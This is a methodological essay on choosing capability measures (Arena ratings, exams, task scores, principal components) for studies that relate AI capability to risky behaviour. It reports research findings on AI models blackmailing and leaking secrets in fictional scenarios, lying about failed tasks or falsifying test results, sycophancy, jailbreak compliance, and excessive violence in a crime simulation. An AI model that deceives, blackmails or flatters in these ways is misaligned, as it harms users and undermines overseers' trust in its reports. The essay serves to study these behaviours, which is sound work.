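Most people use chatbots for tasks such as rewriting a letter or explaining a bug, and multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how well a model does these. Arena's visitors bring new questions every day, so a developer can't simply train on a fixed answer key. The site also covers models from many developers, and in April 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, so researchers can look up the ratings for a particular date. The ratings overlap with other measures of capability. Ren and colleagues found that they had a correlation of 62.1% with the common factor from their benchmarks.

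A preference rating has no maximum score, whereas an exam stops at 100%. But its range still depends on whether voters can tell good answers from better ones. When they can't, they split their votes evenly and the ratings bunch together, however much the models differ. This seems to be happening at the top of the text leaderboard. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese outlet IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November 2026 with 1527 points. The newly added Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the leaderboard since February. Kimi K3 was in 22nd place with 1488, and the rating formula predicts that it would get 44% of the votes in a direct contest with the leader.

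The gap reappears on harder work. In the same week, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which is based on sessions where AI agents do programming jobs, put Fable 5.2 107 points ahead of every other agent. Points on the two leaderboards aren't interchangeable, but a study that used text ratings would treat Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 as equally capable.

Bunching also makes ranks unreliable. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on confidence intervals, and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap. In the November ranking, only two points separated seventh place from tenth. A Spearman correlation calculated from the published order would treat those four models as clearly ranked.

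### When the predictor contains the behaviour

Voters see two answers and often can't check either. They may choose the one that praises their idea, sounds more certain or does what they asked without objections. Safety researchers also try to measure flattery, false confidence and excessive compliance. If voters reward these behaviours, preference ratings partly reflect them, and a regression of flattery on those ratings can slope upward even if flattery doesn't increase with capability.

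Even a small effect matters when ratings are close. Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses 5% of the questions and the other answers them all. If voters choose the refusing model only 10% of the time on those questions, it wins 48% of votes overall and is rated about 14 points lower, even though some of its refusals may have been correct. That difference is more than a third of the gap between first and 22nd place in November.

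There is some evidence that a model can gain on preference tests without becoming more capable in general. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain can't be read as a gain on the live site. That's a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it answers the general concern less well, since Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the live ratings.

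In 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena that was customised "to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena then added the public version separately. A researcher who tested the public version for risky behaviour but used the customised version's rating would have matched one model's behaviour with another model's rating.

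None of these cases isolates flattery or compliance, but researchers could measure their effect with the same method that Arena uses for style. Using the portion of its data that Arena releases, a researcher could label each answer for whether it refuses, agrees with a user's mistake or claims unjustified certainty, then add a term for each behaviour to the Bradley–Terry regression. The coefficients would show how many points each behaviour adds or subtracts, and the adjusted ratings would be a better measure of capability. Arena took a step in this direction in July 2026, when it launched a leaderboard that scores models on factual accuracy as well as on votes.

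### Selective submission

Developers can also raise a rating by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best one. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, the small company Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

The advantage comes from picking the maximum of several uncertain scores. If the scores of $N$ versions vary around the same average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the best one will exceed that average by about

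$$\text{gain} \approx c_N \, \sigma$$

where $c_N$ is roughly 1.5 for 10 versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. With a standard deviation of 10 points, 27 attempts are worth about 20 points.

The dispute between Singh and colleagues and Arena is largely about the size of $\sigma$. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, which implies a standard deviation of about 65. In another, they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, which implies about 27. Arena replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That implies a standard deviation of about 5, roughly the random error expected from 3,000 votes.

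Arena's estimate appears to cover only luck, which fades once new voters rate the published model, and not real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and Arena rightly answered that the confidence intervals overlap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, also with overlapping intervals. If some of that 38-point gap was real, a developer who published the better version would keep the benefit permanently. Arena regards this as helping developers find their best model, and The Decoder reports that the operators see optimising for people's preferences as a good thing. It may well be good for users, but it's a problem for a study of capability, because the version that people like most need not be the most capable.

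Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena's paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple private versions, but it marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

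An error of 10 or 20 points matters little in a study of models ranging from small open ones to the best available, because their ratings can differ by hundreds of points. It matters much more in a comparison of leading developers, because those that run the most private tests may have inflated ratings, which would distort the comparison as leaked exam questions would.

### When a preference rating is defensible

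A preference rating is the right measure when the question is about preference, such as whether the chatbots people like best are also the ones that mislead them. The overlap between being liked and being misleading is then part of the answer.

Human preference ratings are a defensible stand-in for general capability if the study needs only a rough ordering of models that differ widely, and if the behaviour has little to do with pleasing the user. This makes them more suitable for studying covert sabotage than flattery, false confidence or compliance with harmful requests. Researchers should use style-adjusted ratings from a single date, leave out preliminary scores and match each rating to the exact model version and reasoning setting used in the behaviour tests. They also need a second capability measure that doesn't rely on votes, because a trend that appears only with preference ratings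 may come from what voters like.

Ratings are a poor choice for a sample of only leading models, or for ranking developers at equal capability. In late 2026 the top 22 places on the text leaderboard span 39 points, so a few points gained from an appealing style or selective testing can move a model past several rivals.

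## Knowledge tests and scores on tasks close to the behaviour

Exams with a fixed answer key are scored without voters, so a flattering tone doesn't raise a model's score on multiple-choice questions. Any researcher can also give the same questions to a new model. But strong models eventually get nearly everything right, and the questions can leak into training data.

### What the exams ask

MMLU has four-option questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics, so random guessing scores 25%. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. Each question has ten options, which cuts the guessing score to 10%, according to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, has only 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a web search wouldn't turn up the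 answers. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions from experts in many fields, and most need a short written answer.

Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* that leading models score above 88% on MMLU, and treats the test as saturated. Five leading models had reached 87% to 93.8% on GPQA Diamond by December 2025, according to developers' figures collected by R&D World. Humanity's Last Exam has remained useful a little longer. The best model scored 8% in January 2025, when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 74.2% with tools.

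*Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "Legacy Evaluations". The company's current index uses HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam.

### How a ceiling bends the line

Models that differ a good deal can get nearly the same score near the top of an exam. In the R&D World figures, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 92.4% on GPQA Diamond and Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%, a gap of one question in 198. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, the same two models scored 52.9% and 31.1%. The two models may be equally good at graduate science, but a study that used only GPQA would treat them as equally capable in general. A score of 92% on 198 questions also has a margin of error of nearly four points either way, and four of the five models are within two points of each other.

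To illustrate the effect on a regression, suppose that each 20-point increase in underlying capability halves the share of exam questions a model gets wrong and raises its rate of risky behaviour by ten percentage points.

| Model | Underlying capability | Exam score | Risky behaviour rate | Rate predicted from exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 | 50% | 10% | 6% |
| W | 40 | 75% | 20% | 26% |
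| X | 60 | 87.5% | 30% | 35% |
| Y | 80 | 93.8% | 40% | 40% |
| Z | 100 | 96.9% | 50% | 43% |

The rates of risky behaviour form a straight line when plotted against underlying capability, but a curve that rises steeply at the right-hand end when plotted against exam scores. The rate rises by 0.4 percentage points per exam point between V and W, and by 3.2 between Y and Z. Someone who saw only the exam plot might conclude that the best models had suddenly become dangerous.

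Ordinary linear regression on the exam scores gives a slope of 0.77 and the predictions in the last column. The line predicts too low a rate for the strongest model. Even at a perfect score it predicts only 45%, and model Z's rate is already higher. The next model in the series, with a capability of 120 and a rate of 60%, would score 98.4% on the exam, and the line would predict a rate of 44%.

Converting exam scores to log-odds removes most of the bend. The five scores become 0, 1.10, 1.95, 2.71 and 3.43, which are fairly evenly spaced. But the conversion can't restore precision. On a 198-question exam, V and W are about five standard errors apart, while Y and Z are only about one and a half apart, so a few lucky answers could reverse the ranking of the two strongest models.

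A stricter marking rule can also spread out the top scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single tries. When models got credit only for succeeding consistently across repeated tries and closely related prompts, those five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. The extra spread may not reflect a difference in general capability, because 73% of the wrong answers were due to visual perception.

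An old exam may still be usable if the models in the sample vary widely in capability. The ceiling only affects models that score close to it, so scores may still be widely spread in a study that includes small open models.

### Leaked questions

If a model has memorised a share $m$ of the questions and would otherwise get a share $p$ right, its score is

$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)\,p$$

Memorising 20% of an exam raises a model's score from 60% to 68%, or from 90% to 92%. Even the smaller gain matters, because four of the five leading models of December 2025 scored within two points of each other on GPQA Diamond. If every model has memorised the same 20%, their order doesn't change, but the gaps between their scores shrink by a fifth and the slope of a regression on those scores gets steeper by a quarter.

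Leakage is unlikely to affect all models equally. It tends to rise with release date, because models trained after the questions appeared online are more likely to have had them in their training data. Its effect is therefore hard to separate from that of safety training, which also changes over time.

OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench, a hacking test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the known software flaws in the test might have been in the training data. So OpenAI built a new version from flaws found between June and August 2026. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, similarly draws on recent contests and is updated monthly. Fresh questions solve the leakage problem but make scores harder to compare, because models tested in different months may face questions of different difficulty.

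### Knowledge scores and agent behaviour

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of knowledge scores with agents' behaviour. Their July 2026 audit covers up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. They measure capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and on GPQA Diamond. Higher scores on all the audit's safety measures mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation between capability and safety means that more capable models misbehave more. If safety were measured as a rate of risky behaviour, the same pattern would appear as a positive correlation.

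The audit compares the knowledge score with three outcomes. Task success comes from 40 simulated retail tasks in τ²-bench, a test of agents that talk to users and operate software. For the blackmail outcome, each model makes 100 decisions in fictional scenarios and scores higher the more often it avoids both blackmailing anyone and leaking secrets. The jailbreak outcome measures how well a model resists jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues later added newer models for the last two outcomes.

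| Outcome | Rank correlation with knowledge, 2024–25 models | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

In the original set, models that scored higher on knowledge tests did better on the retail tasks and were more likely to blackmail or leak. Across the 20 models with both outcomes, the correlation of knowledge with retail success differs from its correlation with restraint by about 1.0, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.5. This is good evidence that knowledge relates differently to the two outcomes among these models.

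The evidence that knowledge correlates with misconduct is much weaker. The interval around −0.44 runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and the one around −0.16 runs from −0.54 to +0.22, so both include zero. Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation is +0.07. The interval for the change between the two sets also includes zero, so these results don't establish that newer models depart from the old pattern. When Wang and colleagues drew subsets of the larger set with the original mix of developers, the typical correlation was −0.17, so a different mix of developers doesn't by itself explain why the correlation is weaker in the larger set.

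The behaviour rate may average two somewhat different tendencies, because scores on the blackmail and leaking halves of the scenarios correlate at only 0.54 across models.

Separating the models by developer makes the overall trend look even less informative.

| Developer | Knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Knowledge and resisting jailbreaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
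| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Weighted average | −0.14 | +0.26 | |

The averages are near zero because large positive and negative correlations cancel out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's more knowledgeable models behave better on both outcomes, while Mistral's behave worse. Each correlation is based on very few models, and even Mistral's −1.00 would occur by chance one time in 24.

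The differences in level between developers are harder to dismiss. Among three models with nearly the same knowledge score, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. After adjusting the safety ranks for knowledge, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the remaining variation is associated with the developer. On their scale, zero means that developers differ no more than random groups of models would, and one means that the developer accounts for all the remaining variation. Across seven developers, the result is 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks. Leaving out one developer at a time gives values from 0.27 to 0.39 for blackmail and leaks and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks.

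Some of that developer effect could still be practical skill that the exams don't measure, because the knowledge score accounts for only about 36% of the variation in models' ranks on the retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60).

### Two exams, two answers

MMLU and GPQA can correlate differently with the same outcome in the same models. Wang and colleagues compared both with scores on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads stored records of agents at work and judges which are unsafe. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe records the model catches and the share of harmless ones it passes. Across 20 models, it correlates at +0.71 with MMLU and +0.49 with GPQA.

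The correlations depend more on how R-Judge is scored than on which exam is used. If only the harmless records count, they fall to +0.16 and +0.07. They rise to +0.76 and +0.62 with the benchmark's official score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. But F1 is a poor safety score here, because a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. R-Judge tests reading and judgement, so a high correlation with exam scores is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it is the agent.

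After adjustment for knowledge, the clearest association is between the jailbreak outcome and AgentHarm, where a failed attempt counts as safe (correlation +0.72, interval +0.17 to +0.97). Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate. None of the audit's main safety scores has a clear association with task success after this adjustment, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out.

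The audit also shows why researchers should run the exams themselves. When Wang and colleagues used the MMLU scores that developers had published, MMLU was only loosely related (0.42) to the main pattern across their measures. When they ran MMLU themselves under a single procedure, the figure rose to 0.74. However, rerunning the exams left fewer models to compare, because some reasoning models gave too few usable answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a technical mismatch with the test software.

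The remaining models' scores were precise enough. A typical MMLU score had a standard error of 1.6 points, and the standard deviation between models was 8.7 points. For GPQA, the figures were 3.3 and 18.2. The sample of models was a bigger source of instability than measurement error. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was +0.02 among 18 models, but −0.64 among the first seven, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety.

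### Skill on the same kind of task

An agent must be able to work with a test suite to falsify a test result, and physics questions don't measure that ability. Some studies therefore measure capability with tasks that resemble the ones where the misconduct happens.

*DecepEval* does this for nine models in three kinds of work. Agents use tools and report what happened, write code that has to pass tests, or manage long projects in which new facts can overturn earlier decisions. Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and one that adds a reason or an opportunity to deceive. The study measures capability in each kind of work with the closest available benchmark from Artificial Analysis: τ³-Banking for tool use, SciCode for coding and Briefcase for long projects.

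Stronger models generally deceive less in tool use but show a weak tendency to deceive more in coding. Both descriptions are based on a plot, without correlation coefficients. The deception rates below, from the versions that encourage deception, show how uneven the pattern is between a smaller and a larger model from the same company.

| Smaller and larger model | Tool use | Coding | Long projects |
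|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 5 | 66.6% → 36.0% | 28.0% → 64.4% | 97.1% → 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5% → 36.8% | 27.3% → 31.7% | 84.7% → 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | 78.4% → 80.6% | 43.5% → 21.9% | 98.5% → 99.5% |

The Anthropic and OpenAI models follow the overall pattern, but DeepSeek's models show the opposite in both tool use and coding. In the long projects, five of the nine models deceive at least 94% of the time, so this time the ceiling affects the deception rates. Rates in the neutral versions range from 1.5% to 58.3%, so a study of capability could use those versions instead.

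DecepEval uses a different capability benchmark for each type of work, which makes the contrast between trends hard to interpret. Greater skill may reduce deception in tool use and increase it in coding, or τ³-Banking and SciCode may rank the nine models differently. Plotting all three deception rates against each of the three benchmarks would help separate these explanations.

Comparing models of similar skill is still useful. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol score similarly on Briefcase, but when encouraged to deceive in long projects, GLM does so in 94.0% of cases and Sol in 47.8%.

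### When the score and the behaviour share ingredients

A capability score from similar tasks is more likely to overlap with the behaviour rate by construction. Skill can inflate a rate that counts only successful misconduct, but it can also lower one, because an agent that has done its job properly has nothing to hide. Suppose a model completes a share $s$ of its tasks honestly and lies about a share $q$ of its failures:

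$$\text{deception rate} = (1-s)\,q$$

A model that completes 20% of tasks and lies about half its failures has a deception rate of 40%. A model that completes 60% and also lies about half its failures has a rate of 20%. If the study also uses $s$ as its capability measure, the deception rate falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point increase in $s$, although the models are equally dishonest about failure. Reporting lies as a share of failed tasks removes this false trend, since both models then score 50%. DecepEval also reduces the problem by making certain tools fail at fixed points for every model, so that more and less skilled agents face the same failures and have to decide what to say about them.

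The capability score can overlap much more directly with the behaviour being studied. Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 report plots safety against capability for 18 models, three of them in two modes. For its biology plots, half the capability score comes from general benchmarks of coding, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills, and half from five biology tests. Each biology test counts more than twice as much as a general one. In the plot about laboratory protocols, the "safety score" is the average error rate on two tests of finding and fixing mistakes in experiments. One of those tests, ProtocolQA, belongs to the same family as the five biology tests in the capability score.

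The points slope downwards, and they almost have to, because models that are good at biology make fewer mistakes in biology and the plot presents fewer mistakes as less safety. This is a reasonable way to show how useful a model might be to someone with bad intentions, but it doesn't measure whether the model would help them.

Removing the biology tests from the capability axis would not be enough to fix this. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between GPQA alone and the protocol safety score is about −0.86. The same report also gives the same models' refusal rates on dangerous biology questions, and GPQA's correlation with the average refusal rate is about +0.29. The two calculations differ only in whether "safety" means making mistakes or declining to help. Shanghai AI Lab itself plotted hazardous knowledge against refusals and judged that the two may be independent.

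Adding models to the study can also change the composite scores of models already in it, because Shanghai AI Lab rescales each benchmark before averaging so that the worst model in the sample gets 0 and the best gets 1. GPT-4o's 50.0% on GPQA becomes 0.47, because scores in the sample run from 25.2% to 77.8%. Adding a model that scored 93.8% would lower GPT-4o's rescaled score to 0.36, even if its answers stayed the same. Researchers can't plot scores from two editions of such a study together unless they use the same endpoints for both.

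*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) puts the overlap into a formula, with a slider that lets the user choose how much of it to have. The pipeline combines a safety score $s$ with a capability index $c$, both out of 100:

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}\,(100-c)^{w}$$

At $w = 0$ the blended score is the safety score alone. At $w = 0.5$, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 40 gets 69, and one that behaves identically but has a capability of 65 gets 53. A regulator may well want the more capable model to count as the bigger risk, but a researcher who regresses the blended score on capability will find a downward slope caused by the formula.

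### Equal skill, different harm

Skill and behaviour can be measured in the same episodes without this problem if the two scores come from different parts of the record. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigned eight models the role of a criminal in a text-based simulation, with 40 tasks such as theft, smuggling and kidnapping. Each model played every task three times. Other language models judged whether each action would work, and the measure of skill was the average probability of at least partial success.

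The study measured harm with fixed keyword rules that graded the force and destruction in the actions the model wrote, whether or not they succeeded. It then compared that level with what the crime required. A robbery, for instance, allows for threats but not for killing anyone. A run counts as "over-harm" only when the model exceeds the required level, so a model doesn't score as more harmful just for being good at the crime.

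Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally skilled, with success probabilities of 85.2% and 84.2% per turn. Haiku used excessive force or destruction ("over-harm") in 18.3% of its runs and Sonnet in 5.0%, a statistically significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most skilled model, had an over-harm rate of 20.8%, and DeepSeek-R1, the least skilled, had a rate of 23.3%. Across all eight models, skill and over-harm had a rank correlation of −0.02.

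With eight models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.7. The correlation with over-harm also rises from −0.02 to about +0.33 if capability is measured by completed crimes. In the published figures, completed crimes and per-turn success have a rank correlation of zero. Sonnet's individual actions usually worked, but it completed only 14.2% of its crimes, while Doubao 1.6 completed 70.8% with a lower success probability per turn. The comparison between Haiku and Sonnet is therefore more convincing than the flat trend, though the two models match on only one of the two measures of skill.

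### Relevance against overlap

The best measure depends on what the study uses the capability score for. A study claiming that greater skill makes agents more deceptive when coding should use a coding score, because an exam leaves out most of the relevant skill. Exams are better for auditing a safety benchmark, because they have less in common with agents' misconduct. They are also better for comparing developers, provided that the models score well below the maximum and someone has checked for leaked questions. Such a comparison should also include a test of agent skill, because differences in competence may otherwise be mistaken for differences in safety training.

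Researchers can limit the overlap by taking the similar-task score from separate, harmless tasks, much as the commerce study does with its solo profits. Giving every model the same opportunities to misbehave also helps, as does using different graders for skill and behaviour so that one grader's bias toward a model's style doesn't raise both scores.

Even a carefully designed task score does not measure general capability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested ten newer models on breaking into computer systems and on persuading other models to change their votes. GPT-5.2 came second at hacking and last at manipulating votes, where it still succeeded 65.3% of the time. The small Seed-OSS-36B came third from last at hacking but succeeded in 91.7% of the voting tests. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the two skills is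 about −0.04. If a study of several risky behaviours used scores on similar tasks to measure capability, it would need a different horizontal axis for each behaviour, and the slopes would no longer be comparable.

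## A common factor extracted from many benchmarks

A study of several behaviours can use a common factor as its single horizontal axis, but it can't use scores on one kind of task this way. Most researchers extract the factor with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical procedure that combines many columns of scores into one weighted sum.

### From a table of scores to one number

The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The example below uses five invented models, and its last column shows their capability scores from PCA.

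| Model | Knowledge exam | Maths test | Coding test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 30% | 20% | −2.02 |
| Q | 75% | 10% | 30% | −1.65 |
| R | 80% | 70% | 60% | +1.18 |
| S | 85% | 50% | 50% | +0.80 |
| T | 90% | 90% | 40% | +1.69 |

The researcher first standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Five points on the exam, where the models are close together, now count as much as 20 points on the maths test.

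The next step is to find the weights. Model $i$'s capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is its standardised score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that benchmark. PCA picks the weights that spread the models' scores as widely as possible, with the restriction that the squared weights add up to 1. This weighted sum is the first principal component. In matrix terms, the weights are the leading eigenvector of the table of correlations between benchmarks.

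In the example, the exam and the maths test correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with the coding test at 0.6. The weights are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.54. Model T is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean on the exam and on maths, and at the mean on coding, so its score is 0.60 × 1.41 + 0.60 × 1.41 + 0.54 × 0, or 1.69. The five capability scores have a variance of 2.34. The three standardised columns have a total variance of 3, so the component explains 78% of it.

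A score of zero means average for this sample, so adding or removing models changes every model's score. The sign is also arbitrary, because reversing all the weights would explain just as much variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) fixes the sign by requiring scores to correlate positively with models' average results.

Standardising matters a lot when some benchmarks spread models more widely than others. Without it, the maths test in the example would get a weight of 0.93 and the exam 0.19. A plain average of the standardised scores puts the five models in the same order as PCA does. The two methods give different results when some benchmarks correlate with the rest much more strongly than others do.

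### How factor analysis differs

PCA treats all the variation in a benchmark as material for the component. Factor analysis divides it into a part that the benchmark shares with the others and a part of its own. With one factor, the model is

$$z_{ij} = \ell_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is model $i$'s position on the factor, $\ell_j$ is the loading of benchmark $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to that benchmark. The specific parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another, so the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

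The example's three correlations give loadings of 0.89 for the exam, 0.89 for maths and 0.67 for coding. A squared loading is the proportion of a benchmark's variance that it shares with the others, which is 45% for coding. The first principal component accounts for 67% of the coding variance, because PCA doesn't separate shared variance from variance specific to one benchmark. When the models are scored, the standard estimate of the factor gives the coding test about a quarter of the weight of either other test, whereas PCA gives it nine-tenths.

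*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that PCA amounts to a factor model with the specific term, the part of a benchmark's score that it doesn't share with other benchmarks, set to zero. Kearns prefers factor analysis because an awkward answer format or an oddly worded prompt can lower scores on one benchmark, and the specific term keeps such quirks out of the capability estimate. But the specific term also absorbs real skill. In a study of agents that falsify test results, coding ability may matter more than what the coding test shares with a knowledge exam, and factor analysis would leave much of that ability out of the estimate.

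The two methods' percentages are not comparable because they are shares of different totals. In Zhu's data, the first principal component explains 79.4% of all the variance, while the first of three factors explains 74.5% of the shared variance. The factor figure would have been 100% by definition if Zhu had extracted only one factor.

### What the percentage explained means

Papers often present the first component's share as evidence of a general capability. Most of the information in it is the average correlation between the benchmarks. If all $k$ benchmarks correlate equally with one another, at $r$, then equal weights are best. Each row of the correlation table adds up to $1+(k-1)r$, which is the variance of the component, and the total variance is $k$. So

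$$\text{share} = \frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks with a mean correlation of 0.675. The formula gives a share of 8.425 divided by 12, or 70.2%, and they report 70.8%. Zhu also used 12 benchmarks, with a mean correlation of 0.79. The formula gives 80.8%, and the reported share is 79.4%. Although real correlations are unequal, their average alone predicts the share to within about a percentage point in both cases.

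The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of benchmarks. With $r$ at 0.675, the share is 74% for five benchmarks and 68% for fifty, although fifty give a steadier score because the quirks of single tests average out. The first component explains some of the variance even when the benchmarks are unrelated. In a table of random numbers the size of Zhu's, with 96 rows, its share would exceed 15% only one time in twenty.

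The first component can therefore explain a high share of the variance even when the battery is small or narrow. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95.25% for a set of cybersecurity tasks and ten models. The first component of a cybersecurity battery can only measure skill at cybersecurity, however much variance it explains.

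### Safety benchmarks against the first component

Ren and colleagues brought this method to safety research in 2024. They scored 26 chat models, trained to follow instructions and converse, and separately 27 base models, trained only to continue text. The capability benchmarks cover common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA), logic and general reasoning (LogiQA and BBH), school science, medicine and general knowledge (ARC Challenge, MedQA and MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

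They arranged every safety score so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that the more capable models look less safe.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | +82.2% | +70.3% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | +81.2% | +69.7% |
| Arena ratings | Winning people's votes | +62.1% | |
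| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the jailbreaks | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI, utility score | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP | Getting questions on weapons-related knowledge wrong | −88.6% | −90.6% |

The most extreme correlations are the easiest to explain. ETHICS tests whether models recognise moral considerations, which takes knowledge and reading skill, so scores rise with capability. WMDP inverts the accuracy on a knowledge test, so its correlation with capability is negative by construction. Sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI come closer to measuring propensity, and more capable models did worse on both.

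MACHIAVELLI's correlation of −49.9% counts as low under Ren and colleagues' 40% threshold. This makes sense for their purpose, because a developer can't pass off a capability gain as safety progress on a benchmark where more capable models tend to score lower. For a study of risky behaviour, the size of the correlation matters regardless of its sign, and −49.9% is substantial. Its 95% interval is wide, from about −74% to −14%. An observed correlation of 40% would have an interval from about 1% to 68%, so a benchmark slightly above the threshold is not clearly different from one slightly below it. Both intervals treat the 26 models as independent, although eight belong to the Qwen1.5 series.

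A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend more on how it scores a property than on the property itself. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ren and colleagues measured it in two ways and correlated each with accuracy on MMLU rather than with the capability score. Among chat models, the correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error.

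The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome. Suppose one model is always 90% confident on yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. The difference comes entirely from accuracy, so a developer who reported the Brier score could present a more accurate model as a better calibrated one. Calibration error also has this problem, since its correlation with accuracy on PIQA was 47.9%.

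The capability score correlates with MATH at only 61.5% among chat models, even though MATH is part of the battery, and at 77.7% with GPQA, which is not. The component leans towards common sense because the battery has several common-sense tests and only two of mathematics. Qwen1.5 72B Chat scores 0.76 and Mistral 7B Instruct 0.72, although the Qwen model is about ten times as large. The base models from the same two series score 2.14 and 0.08. The gap nearly vanishes after chat training, which suggests that the score reflects a model's ability to handle the test format as well as its knowledge.

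### Correlations that record past practice

A correlation across released models depends on which models developers happened to build. Safety training changes alongside capability, so a safety benchmark may correlate with capability only because developers improved both at once. The correlation can also change while the benchmark stays the same. If developers began removing weapons-related knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation would move from strongly negative towards positive. A benchmark's designer could also lower an unwanted correlation by adding a few weak models with heavy safety training to the sample.

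The best reply is to accept all this and narrow the claim. The correlation is a first guess at which problems will persist as models improve under current methods, and researchers should recalculate it when the methods change, as Ren and colleagues recommend. Comparing models that share a training recipe also removes part of the confounding. Base models have not been through chat training, when developers do much of their safety work. Sycophancy correlates with capability almost identically in base and chat models, so differences in chat training are unlikely to be the main reason for the trend.

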